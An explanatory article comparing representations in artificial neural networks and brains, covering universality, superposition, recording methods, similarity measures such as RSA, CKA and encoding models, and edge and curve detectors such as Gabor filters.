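# Shared representations in artificial neural networks and brains

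## Brains, artificial networks and the claim that they learn the same features

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text, by adjusting a large number of internal connections. Brains perform similar tasks with living cells. Since the early 2010s, researchers have presented the same pictures or sentences to networks and to animals or people, and compared the activity inside each. The activity was similar enough that some researchers proposed that networks and brains learn the same internal description of the world.

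The proposal is called universality, and researchers disagree about it. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the view that brains and networks all converge on the same structures, and objects that strong versions conflict with systematic differences between perceptual systems. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects much evidence that networks resemble one another. It is more cautious about brains, reporting that similar representations have been found in some cases but that how far the match extends "remains controversial".

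### Artificial networks

An artificial network consists of simple units, which most authors call neurons. Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019), in *Neural network models and deep learning*, describe the most common kind. The unit multiplies each of its inputs x by a weight w, adds up the products, adds a constant b (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

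A common choice for f is the rectifier, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The weighted sum measures how well the inputs match the weights. Among inputs of equal overall strength, the one with the same pattern as the weights gives the largest total, so a unit with positive weights along a bar and negative weights around it responds most to a bright bar on a dark background.

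Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The nonlinear step lets later layers build on what earlier ones compute; without it, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. A layer's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces across the layer. A feature is a property of the input that is represented by a single neuron or by a direction in the layer's activity, meaning a fixed weighted combination of neurons.

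Training sets the network's weights, which start as random numbers. The training program runs the network on a small batch of examples and measures the error of its outputs. It then uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backward through the layers, to find how much a small change in each weight would change the error. Using gradient descent, it shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with the next batch. The error usually depends only on the outputs, and nobody specifies what a unit in a middle layer should respond to, so a resemblance between such a unit and a brain cell needs an explanation.

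Many of the comparisons with vision use convolutional networks. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) compares how these networks and the brain work. In a convolutional network, a unit's weights form a small grid called a filter, and the network applies the same filter at every position in the image. The result is a feature map, which records where the filter's pattern occurs. A pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the map, so a slight shift of the pattern makes little difference to the next layer. After several rounds of filtering and pooling, the network produces one output per category. AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network, made the design famous in 2012, when it far outperformed its rivals at sorting photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million, into a thousand categories. Another classic, InceptionV1,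 has around 10,000 neurons. Contributors to the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill, set out to examine it neuron by neuron.

### Neurons and brain areas

A biological neuron receives signals from other neurons at synapses, the contact points on its branches (dendrites). It sends out brief electrical pulses, or spikes, along a single fibre, the axon. Its firing rate is the number of spikes it emits in a given time. Researchers comparing brains with artificial networks usually treat this rate as the counterpart of an artificial unit's output.

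The analogy between artificial networks and brains is loose. An artificial unit can excite some of its targets and inhibit others, whereas a real neuron, according to Dale's law, has the same chemical action at all its synapses. The cortex also has many loops. Logothetis (2012) writes in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* that synapses carrying signals from the thalamus, the relay station for the senses, make up less than 10–20% of the total even in the cortical layers that receive them; the rest come from other cortical cells. A standard convolutional network has no loops, so Lindsay takes it as a model of only the earliest stage of seeing, before recurrent processing has much effect.

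Each visual neuron has a receptive field, the part of the input that can change its response. In the mid-twentieth century David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex that respond to a light or dark bar at one position and angle. A neuron's tuning curve plots its response against the bar's angle and peaks at the neuron's preferred orientation. Besides these neurons, called simple cells, they found complex cells, which also prefer one orientation but tolerate shifts in position. They concluded that a complex cell probably combines input from several simple cells. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the Neocognitron, a working model based on the two cell types. The filters and pooling steps of later convolutional networks descend from it.

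The primary visual cortex, V1, is the first cortical stage of the ventral stream, the chain of areas (V1, V2, V4 and inferior temporal cortex, or IT) that supports object recognition in primates. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* gives the usual account, in which V1 neurons respond to local edges, V4 neurons to the curvature of an object's boundary, and IT neurons to more complex shapes, with receptive fields growing along the stream. Receptive fields also grow with depth in a convolutional network, but this is a poor argument for convergence because stacking filters enlarges them regardless of training. Lindsay makes the general point that engineers deliberately copied parts of the visual system, so only matches they did not build in can validate the network as a model of that system.

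The medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and the cortex around it, lies further on. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes the patient H.M., who could no longer form new memories after surgeons removed this region on both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. He still did about as well as other people on tests of perception. The region matters here because it contains concept cells, neurons that fire for one particular person, place or thing across photographs and names.

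### What the instruments record

Brain recording methods limit how closely researchers can compare a brain with a network. Researchers can measure the activity of every unit in a network exactly, for any number of inputs, but each method of recording brain activity gives a partial and somewhat distorted sample.

Electrodes measure spikes most directly. According to Logothetis, a fine electrode picks up the spikes of individual neurons next to its tip, the pooled spiking of small populations within 100–300 micrometres, and slower voltage changes from activity at synapses up to 3 millimetres away. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021) state in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* that electrodes can time spikes to better than a millisecond and that the latest probes can record thousands of neurons at once. Software then has to assign each spike to a neuron, and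 it tends to miss or merge neurons that fire rarely.

Calcium imaging relies on a protein that glows when calcium enters an active neuron. A microscope can follow tens of thousands of neurons this way and return to the same ones for days, but only within about a millimetre of the brain's surface and usually at 1 to 30 frames a second. The glow measures spikes only indirectly, so a rapid burst can produce a much larger signal than the same number of spikes spread out.

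Siegle and colleagues compared 41,578 imaged neurons with 11,030 neurons recorded by electrodes, all from the visual cortex of mice that watched the same stimuli. The two methods agreed on which stimuli neurons prefer, but a larger share of neurons responded in the electrode recordings, and the responsive neurons were more selective in the imaging data. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology*, also found differences in single-neuron selectivity between spikes and fluorescence. The recording method can therefore change whether a network unit and a neuron appear equally sharply tuned, but it should have little effect on whether they appear to prefer the same stimulus.

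Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) works on people without surgery and covers the whole brain, but at a much lower spatial resolution. It measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. Each measurement comes from a voxel, a small cube of tissue that *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* in Scientific American estimates can hold about a million brain cells. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* reports that the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of responses to photographs, has voxels 1.8 millimetres wide and one scan of the brain every 1.6 seconds. The fMRI signal also does not simply track spikes. Logothetis describes experiments that combined electrodes and fMRI in monkeys, in which the blood response stayed strong while spiking was absent.

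To record single neurons in people, researchers depend on epilepsy patients, in whom surgeons place electrodes to find the source of the seizures. Such recordings are scarce. *Dataset of human-single neuron activity during a Sternberg working memory task* calls its dataset large, and it holds 1,809 neurons from 21 patients. Arruda and Quian Quiroga point out that neighbouring neurons in the medial temporal lobe typically respond to unrelated things. An fMRI voxel averages over all of them, so fMRI cannot replace single-neuron recordings for studying concept cells.

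### The three claims of "Zoom In"

The first essay of the Circuits thread gave the idea of shared features its best-known form. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims about artificial networks:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, often to single neurons, and people can study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a set of features together with the weighted connections between them, and people can understand these too.
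3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This is universality.

They presented all three claims as speculative and compared them with the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims are still accepted, but the third was badly wrong.

Universality had the least support. Olah and colleagues had found a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in several networks of different design and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence "anecdotal". They also recognised that correlations between neurons in two networks would not prove that the networks had learned the same feature, because detectors for different features, such as fur texture and a dog's body, fire on many of the same photographs. A proper test would characterise a feature in detail and then show that the same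 feature, rather than one correlated with it, forms in many models.

"Zoom In" discusses brains only briefly, after artificial networks. It says that if universality holds among artificial networks, it is tempting to ask whether biological ones learn similar features. Curve detectors seem encouraging, since neuroscientists believe that brains have them. According to the paper, the most exciting result would be for networks to predict a feature unknown in biology that someone then found in a brain, which would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors, which respond to a boundary between coarse and fine texture, as a candidate. The preference for prediction makes sense, because a researcher who compares ten thousand artificial neurons with a list of known brain cells will probably find a few that look right in hindsight.

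### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Comparing the responses of individual neurons is an unreliable way to look for shared features, even between two artificial networks, because many neurons do not represent just one thing. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic. Their example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. They concluded that the neuron was not detecting some subtle visual property shared by cats and cars, because images optimised to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

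Their explanation starts from another part of the same network. One layer contains a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They named this superposition. It uses fewer neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colours represented by two neurons. Suppose the colours take directions 120 degrees apart, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87), and the next layer has one unit per colour, whose weights equal that colour's direction. When red occurs alone, the red unit receives 1 and the other two receive −0.5, which the rectifier turns into zero, so the readout is perfect. When red and green occur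 together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the red and green units each receive only 0.5. Two neurons can therefore represent three features if the features rarely occur together. The gain is far larger in spaces of many dimensions, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A team at Anthropic, an AI company, tested the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training small networks on artificial data and varying how often each feature occurred. They found that the networks do store extra features this way when features are sparse. The paper adds that neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. Superposition may not explain every polysemantic neuron, though. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition and polysemanticity as related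 but distinct, with superposition as a possible cause of polysemanticity in some cases.

Rotating the three colour directions by 45 degrees gives a second network that holds the same colours at the same angles to one another and reads them out equally well. Yet neither of its neurons responds to the colours as either neuron of the first network does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a network's neurons, the axes supplied by its architecture, need not line up with the feature directions it learns in training. Neuron-to-neuron matching can therefore miss a feature that both systems have.

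Comparing individual neurons can also suggest a match that is not there. The artificial neuron 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars, so if an experimenter shows only animals, it will look like a cat neuron and may appear to match a cell in a monkey's cortex. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) describes a partial remedy for comparisons between artificial networks. Researchers first train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed activity into cleaner features, and then compare those features. In brains, an electrode still records neurons rather than separated features, and only the few neurons within its reach.

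### What "shared" can mean

Two systems can share a feature, a circuit that computes it, or the geometry of a whole population's activity. Each is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

To show that a brain and an artificial network share a feature, a researcher has to find a neuron or a direction in activation space in each that responds to the same property. The stimuli must be varied enough to distinguish that property from others that often occur with it, as fur does with dogs. In brains, this usually requires recordings from single neurons.

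A claim of a shared circuit is stronger than a claim of a shared feature, because different circuits can compute the same feature. InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues found that over three layers the network keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, each inhibiting the other, and then joins them. They note that it could have used a cruder detector for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The two designs might be hard to tell apart from their responses to ordinary photographs alone, but the weights distinguish them, and researchers can read the weights of an artificial network.

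The equivalent in a brain is a wiring diagram of neurons whose responses have also been recorded. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, produced one for about a cubic millimetre. They imaged the responses of an estimated 75,909 neurons in a single mouse, cut the same tissue into 27,972 slices, and spent about six months photographing the slices with electron microscopes. The reconstruction has more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. People have so far corrected the automatic tracing for only a subset of the neurons, and with this much work involved, such evidence will stay rare for some time.

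Geometry describes which inputs a system represents as similar. Two systems share a geometry if most pairs of photographs that produce similar activity across a population in one also do so in the other, even if no single neuron in one matches a neuron in the other. The two colour networks are an extreme case, with identical geometry and no matching neurons. The comparison needs only population activity, so it works with fMRI as well as with electrodes, and much of the evidence about brains comes from it. It does not reveal which neurons carry the information or how they compute it.

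Comparing networks by their circuits can give a different result from comparing them by the geometry of their activity. Earlier work reported that small networks trained only on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, arrive at different circuits, which looked like a counterexample to universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examined such networks, found that their activity has the same shape up to a change of coordinates, and concluded that universality may be true after all.

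## How two representations are compared

Researchers compare representations either neuron by neuron or across whole populations. No method detects every difference, so two systems can match perfectly on one measure and differ on another.

### One neuron at a time

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to present thousands of photographs and see which excite it most. These dataset examples show what drives the neuron under ordinary conditions, but they do not isolate the cause. If the top photographs all show dogs, the neuron might respond to snouts, fur or the grass in the background.

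To measure a tuning curve, an experimenter varies one property of a stimulus, such as a bar's angle, and keeps the others constant, which isolates that property's effect on the response. If the orientation curves of an artificial neuron and a brain cell have the same peak and width, the two prefer the same orientation, at least for that kind of bar. The curves do not show how either responds to properties that the experimenter did not vary, such as colour.

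Researchers can optimise an image to excite a neuron without first guessing which property the neuron responds to. For artificial networks, this technique is called feature visualization. A program starts from random noise, uses backpropagation to work out how each pixel affects the neuron's output, and changes the pixels slightly to raise that output. After many rounds, the image contains a pattern that is sufficient to excite the neuron. This can distinguish a neuron that responds to fur from one that responds to dogs, although a single optimised image does not show what else the neuron responds to.

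Neuroscientists cannot backpropagate through a living brain, so they train a digital twin, a network that predicts the responses of particular recorded neurons. They use the twin to create most exciting inputs, which are images optimised to excite a chosen neuron, and then show them to the animal. If the images drive the real neuron strongly, the twin's prediction was correct for images unlike those it was trained on.

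Some twins that predict responses to photographs well fail this test. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* offers an explanation. Photographs cover only a small part of the range of possible images, so large errors in some of the twin's weights barely affect its predictions for photographs. Optimisation can change an image in ways that make those errors matter, and the resulting image excites the twin but not the neuron.

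When there are too many neurons to interpret, researchers can correlate the neurons' responses to the same inputs. *Universality* (Yao and Feucht, 2024) describes a search for "Rosetta neurons", in which two neurons from different networks match if each is among the neurons most strongly correlated with the other. Features that usually occur together, such as fur and dogs, can still produce false matches.

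### Encoding models and the noise ceiling

An encoding model predicts each recorded neuron or voxel from a weighted sum of all the units in a network layer. Suppose a researcher shows P images to a network and an animal. The network's activity fills a table X, with one row per image and one column per unit, and the brain's responses fill a table Y with the same rows. Ridge regression, which Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, used on 32 vision networks, finds the weights β that minimise

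‖Xβ − Y‖² + α‖β‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A layer often has more units than there are images, so without a penalty many different sets of weights would fit the data perfectly. The researcher fits the weights β on some of the images, predicts the responses to the rest, and correlates the predictions with the recordings.

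Laboratories fit the regression in different ways. *Don't stop the training (2022)*, a study of responses to sound, tried 40 penalties between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁸ for each voxel. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2 (2023)* describes the procedure of Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain recordings. Brain-Score splits the images into ten parts and tests on each part in turn. For each test, it uses only the other nine parts to compress the layer into 25 components that vary with the neural responses and to fit a prediction of the responses from those components. Canatar and colleagues found that this method and ridge regression rank networks in nearly the same order.

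The resulting correlation is hard to interpret on its own, because a brain's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next. The noise ceiling is the score that a perfect model would get. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the formula for responses averaged over n presentations:

noise ceiling = √(σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₙ²/n))

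Here σₛ² is the variance that the stimuli cause and σₙ² is the variance of the noise in a single presentation. If the two are equal, the ceiling is 0.71 for one presentation and 0.95 for an average of ten.

Researchers cannot observe the noise-free response, so they estimate the ceiling from repeats. A common method divides the repeats into two halves, averages each half and correlates the averages. Each half's average has twice the noise variance of the full average, so the Spearman–Brown correction turns the correlation r into 2r/(1 + r). The ceiling is the square root of this corrected value. If r is 0.6, the corrected value is 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.87.

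According to Maier and colleagues, who cite work by van Bree and others, researchers often forget to take the square root of the corrected value. They treat that value as the highest possible correlation, although it is the upper limit on the share of variance that a model can explain. In the example, a model with a correlation of 0.6 would appear to reach 80% of the ceiling instead of 69%.

Maier and colleagues also tested the usual estimators on simulated recordings with a known ceiling, and compared the results with fMRI and EEG data. The estimates are too low when the response itself changes between repeats, as it does when each "repeat" is a different person. One of these estimators predicts a person's responses from those of a growing number of other people, then extrapolates to an infinite number. Its low estimates may explain why published models often score above their supposed ceiling.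 When only a low estimate is available, they recommend reporting a range, so a raw score of 0.4 with an estimated ceiling of 0.5 would become "between 0.4 and 0.8".

### Comparing the geometry of two populations

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) involves no fitting. The researcher takes every pair of inputs i and j and computes how far apart their activity patterns are in system A, then does the same in system B:

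D_A(i, j) = ‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖ and D_B(i, j) = ‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖

The RSA score is the correlation between the two lists of distances. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, point out that researchers have to choose a distance measure and a type of correlation. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) cautions that later brain areas may not have access to the whole pattern a researcher measures.

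Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares similarities instead of distances. First, the researcher subtracts each neuron's average over all inputs. The similarity of two inputs is then the inner product of their activity patterns: multiply the two responses of each neuron and add up the products. If K and L are the resulting tables for the two systems,

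CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 when the two tables are proportional. Directions along which activity varies most have the greatest influence on the score, because they contribute the largest entries.

Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only local structure. For each input, the researcher lists the k most similar inputs in each system, counts how many appear on both lists, divides by k and averages over all inputs. This measure was used to support the Platonic representation hypothesis, which proposes that capable networks converge on one representation of the world. The result depends heavily on how many inputs are available as neighbours. The essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* reports that agreement between vision and language networks fell from about 0.135 with 1,024 inputs to about 0.001 with 15 million, when only the nearest neighbour counted. Even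 0.001 is far above chance, since two unrelated systems would agree about once in 15 million cases. A raw overlap score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of inputs and the chance level.

### Geometry can match when neurons do not

Suppose system A has two neurons, and system B is A rotated by 45 degrees, so that an activity pattern (x, y) becomes (0.707(x − y), 0.707(x + y)). Three photographs produce these responses:

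| Photograph | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (0.707, 0.707) |
| Dog | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.424, 0.707) |
| Car | (0, 1) | (−0.707, 0.707) |

In both systems the distance is 0.283 between cat and dog, 1.414 between cat and car, and 1.131 between dog and car. RSA and CKA both give a perfect score, each photograph has the same nearest neighbour, and a linear regression predicts B from A without error. However, both neurons in A respond differently to the cat and the car, while B's second neuron responds at 0.707 to all three photographs. An experimenter who recorded only that neuron would conclude that it does not distinguish the cat from the car.

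A small set of stimuli can hide a mismatch between neurons. B's first neuron still rises and falls exactly in step with A's first, but only because the responses to the three photographs lie on a straight line. A fourth photograph, of a cat beside a car, might give (1, 1) in A and therefore (0, 1.414) in B. The distances would still agree perfectly, but the highest correlation between any neuron in A and any neuron in B would fall to 0.85.

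Stretching an axis has the reverse effect. If A's first neuron responds ten times as strongly, its tuning is unchanged, and a regression without a penalty can undo the change by dividing one weight by ten. But the RSA score falls, because the distance between the photograph of a car and the photograph of a cat beside a car grows from 1 to 10, while the distance between the photograph of a cat and the photograph of both stays at 1.

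| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same |
|---|---|
| Correlation between single neurons | Rescaling or shifting a neuron's responses |
| Encoding model | With a ridge penalty, rotating or reflecting the network's activity; without one, any reversible linear mixing of its neurons |
| RSA with straight-line distances | Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly rescaling the whole pattern |
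| Linear CKA | The same changes as for RSA |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Any change that leaves each input's k nearest neighbours the same |

Whether a rotation can change the RSA score depends on the distance used. Many researchers use one minus the correlation between two activity patterns. This calculation subtracts each pattern's average across neurons, so a rotation can change the score.

An encoding model also tests the match in only one direction. It tests whether the network contains the information needed to predict brain activity, so a network can score well even if most of its features have no counterpart in the brain.

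### Confounded stimuli and untrained networks

Two systems can have similar geometry because of the stimuli rather than anything the systems share. Dujmović and colleagues demonstrated this with birds, dogs, aeroplanes and bicycles, each described by two numbers. They defined two systems that transform the numbers differently. The similarity of two objects depends on the straight-line distance between them in one system and on the angle between them, as seen from the origin, in the other.

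For birds and bicycles, distance and angle happen to vary together, so the two systems' geometries correlate strongly. The correlation is low for dogs and aeroplanes, where distance and angle do not vary together, although neither system has changed. The paper calls the misleading agreement a "mimic effect" and the dependence on the choice of stimuli a "modulation effect". It argues that ordinary photograph collections are prone to the same problem because their categories form hierarchies. A network that relied on texture and a brain that relied on shape could both place dogs near cats and far from cars.

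Critics have claimed that networks predict IT largely by processing the background behind an object. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) replies that IT itself carries information about more than the object's category, so a good model should reproduce its responses to backgrounds. This reply is fair if the aim is to predict IT, but it does not help a researcher who wants to use the score as evidence that a network and a monkey recognise objects in the same way.

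Even random networks can appear similar, because pictures that resemble each other tend to produce similar activity in any network. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks (2022)* compares the first layers of ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, after correcting for the similarity of the inputs themselves. With this correction, two random networks still had a CKA of 0.43, compared with 0.72 for a trained network and a further-trained version of it.

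An untrained network is a useful baseline. It has the same architecture and receives the same images, so its score shows how much of the match arises without learning. Canatar and colleagues found that training clearly improved predictions of V2, V4 and IT but made only a small difference in V1. A second V1 dataset with more stimuli gave a similar result. A high score in V1 is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned the features found there. Tuning curves from individual neurons would be better evidence.

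### What a regression score measures

Critics of encoding models argue that a network can score well because its activity has many dimensions. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, measure effective dimensionality with the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the network's activity along one of its principal directions. Variance spread equally over ten directions gives a value of 10, and variance almost entirely in one direction gives a value close to 1. The paper brings together results from three laboratories, covering mouse entorhinal cortex, monkey IT and human auditory cortex, and in all three, prediction scores rose roughly with the logarithm of this value. It suggests that activity that varies along more directions simply gives the regression more to fit with.

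Schaeffer and colleagues' main example is the grid cell, a neuron in the entorhinal cortex that fires at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Earlier researchers had reported that networks develop such cells when they learn to track their own position, and had used regression to argue that these networks were excellent models of the entorhinal cortex. Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks on the task. Most learned it, but grid-like cells appeared only with a training target designed to produce them. Those networks also developed a single grid spacing, whereas animals have several. The high regression scores had not revealed either problem.

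*Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* argues that researchers used prediction of neural responses in place of a definition of a good model, then selected networks for properties that suit linear regression. It calls this an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

Feather and colleagues disagree. They note that scores on brain benchmarks have levelled off or fallen in several areas, which would be surprising if researchers could raise them at will, and that the largest gains came from genuine advances in AI. They also cite a simple recurrent network, from an earlier paper by Schaeffer's group, that predicts activity in entorhinal cortex well despite low effective dimensionality. This shows that a good score does not require high dimensionality, but the trend still holds despite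 this one exception.

*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs (2019)* found no significant relation between the number of features in a layer and its score in IT, and a modest one in V4. A layer with many features can still have few effective dimensions, which weakens this result as evidence against the criticism.

Canatar and colleagues provide a more precise way to settle the matter, by splitting the prediction error into a sum over the principal directions of the network's activity:

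error = W₁E₁ + W₂E₂ + …

Wᵢ is the share of the brain's response variance that lies along direction i, so it measures alignment between the network and the brain. Eᵢ is the fraction of that variance that the regression fails to capture. It depends on the network's spectrum (its variances λ) and the number of training images, but not on the brain. Regression learns high-variance directions from fewer images, so a network predicts well when the brain's responses lie mostly along the network's high-variance directions.

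The formula matched the measured errors closely, with an R² of 0.97 in V4 and IT and 0.9 in V1 and V2. Combining the spectrum of an early layer with the alignment of a late one, and the reverse, showed that late layers predicted IT better mainly because of their alignment, while early layers predicted V1 better mainly because of their spectrum. The critics' explanation therefore fits V1 better than IT. The same total error can also come from predicting a few directions badly or many slightly badly, and a single score does not distinguish these cases.

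Networks that compute the same function can have different similarity scores. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation (2026)* describes a method for changing a network's weights while keeping its function fixed. Applying it to the highest-ranked network on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard moved the IT score between 0.618 and 0.719. On images and recording sites not used to steer the weights, the range was 0.039, which is the fairer figure because the larger range includes some fitting to the test itself. *Not all solutions are created equal (2026)* shows mathematically that, in linear networks, RSA scores can vary unpredictably among weight settings that compute the same function, unless further constraints force a unique geometry.

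Measures can understate similarity too. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment (2025)* used sparse autoencoders to separate a network's mixed features before predicting fMRI responses from one person's visual cortex, and the predictions improved. But a sparse autoencoder usually has more units than the layer it decomposes, so some of the gain may come from the extra dimensions.

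### Using another brain as the standard

Feather and colleagues propose a "NeuroAI Turing Test" to give model scores a clear target. Alan Turing's test required a machine's conversation to be indistinguishable from a person's. The new test also requires the model's internal activity to differ from a brain's by no more than one brain's activity differs from another's.

The researcher chooses a measure, such as RSA or regression, and uses it to calculate the distance between every pair of animals. The researcher then uses the same measure to compare the model with each animal, and corrects both sets of results for noise. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the model-to-animal and animal-to-animal distances, and the model-to-animal distances are not systematically larger. To pass fully as a model of a whole organism, it must also match behaviour.

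The similarity between two healthy monkeys' brains is usually lower than the noise ceiling, which reflects only how consistently one brain responds. A model that falls short of the ceiling may therefore already resemble a monkey as closely as a second monkey does. Feather and colleagues report that models nearly reach this level of similarity on common datasets from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), while models of part of the frontal cortex remain far below it.

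Small samples make the test easier to pass. Many monkey studies use only two animals, which gives only one pair to compare, and so little data will seldom reveal a statistical difference even if one exists. The authors accept that limited data can make the test too lenient, but see this as a fault of the datasets. They recommend checking whether agreement between animals keeps rising as researchers add neurons, stimuli and repeats. In mouse visual cortex, for example, extrapolated agreement approaches its maximum faster with electrode recordings than with calcium imaging, so the recording method affects how demanding the standard is.

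Under RSA with straight-line distances, a rotated copy of a monkey's activity would count as a match even if none of the copy's neurons had a counterpart in the monkey. Data from more animals would not solve this problem. Feather and colleagues therefore recommend the most restrictive comparison that suits the scientific question.

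## Edge and curve detectors

Edge detectors are the oldest match between brains and artificial networks. The simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in the cat have receptive fields with long, parallel zones. Light in one zone raises the cell's firing rate, and light in the zone beside it lowers the rate. A bright bar that covers only the excitatory zone therefore produces the strongest response. If the bar turns, its light falls on both zones and the two effects largely cancel. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a simple cell gets this layout by adding up signals from thalamic cells whose small, round receptive fields lie in a row.

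### Gabor filters

Researchers usually model a simple cell's receptive field as a Gabor filter, a patch of stripes that fades towards its borders:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) × cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

In a Gabor filter, the cosine makes the stripes. The wavelength λ is the distance from one bright stripe to the next, the angle θ rotates the pattern, and the phase φ shifts the stripes sideways. The exponential is a bell-shaped window, with σ setting its size and γ its length along the stripes. If the window is narrow, a phase of 0° gives a bright bar between two dark ones, and a phase of 90° gives a bright half beside a dark half, which matches an edge. The filter's response is a weighted sum of the pixels, like that of an artificial unit, so researchers can compare Gabor filters directly with the weights in a network's first layer.

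The standard account of how complex cells tolerate shifts in position is the energy model of 1985. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a sum of squared outputs from a few filters with the same orientation and different phases. For example, suppose two filters have phases that differ by 90°, and the image contains stripes of matching width, shifted by an amount p. The filters output A cos p and A sin p, where A depends on the contrast. Each output changes as the stripes move, but the sum of their squares is always A².

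### Sparse coding

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that filters of this kind can come from natural images alone. Their program describes each small image patch I as a sum of learned patterns dᵢ, each multiplied by a strength cᵢ, and minimises

E = Σ (I(x, y) − Σ cᵢdᵢ(x, y))² + α Σ S(cᵢ)

The first term adds up the squared reconstruction error over all pixels. The second is a penalty on the strengths, weighted by α. S can be, for example, the absolute value. Suppose the program can reproduce a patch either with one pattern at strength 1 or with four non-overlapping patterns at strength 0.5 each. Both descriptions have the same total energy, since 4 × 0.5² = 1, but the penalty is α for the single pattern and 2α for the four. The penalty therefore favors sparse descriptions, meaning ones in which few patterns are active.

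Learning alternates between two steps. The program first finds the best strengths for each patch while keeping the patterns fixed. It then adjusts the patterns slightly to lower the reconstruction error over many patches. The size of the patterns must be limited, or the program could avoid the penalty by making every pattern larger and every strength smaller. After many rounds, patterns that began as noise become small, oriented and striped, much like the receptive fields in V1.

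The program had no labels and no recordings from animals. Fel and colleagues note that its success supported Horace Barlow's hypothesis that the brain efficiently encodes what it senses. That success does not prove that V1 minimises this particular quantity, because networks trained on a different task, naming photographs, learn similar filters. According to Olah and colleagues, it is widely accepted that vision networks trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in their first layer. The edge match is thus very reliable, but we can infer little from it about how either system recognises objects.

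### From edges to shapes in InceptionV1

Contributors to the Circuits thread sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families. They defined the families by hand and considered some little more than convenient groupings. Most neurons in the first layer were Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors. The filters looked messier than those of other networks, and the researchers suspected that InceptionV1's older training methods were the cause.

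The Gabor filters nearly always came in pairs with opposite signs, one responding to light on the left of an edge and the other to light on the right. If the weighted sum for the first filter is r, the sum for the second is −r. The rectifier turns these into max(0, r) and max(0, −r), which add up to |r|. A neuron that adds the two outputs therefore responds to the edge whichever side is brighter.

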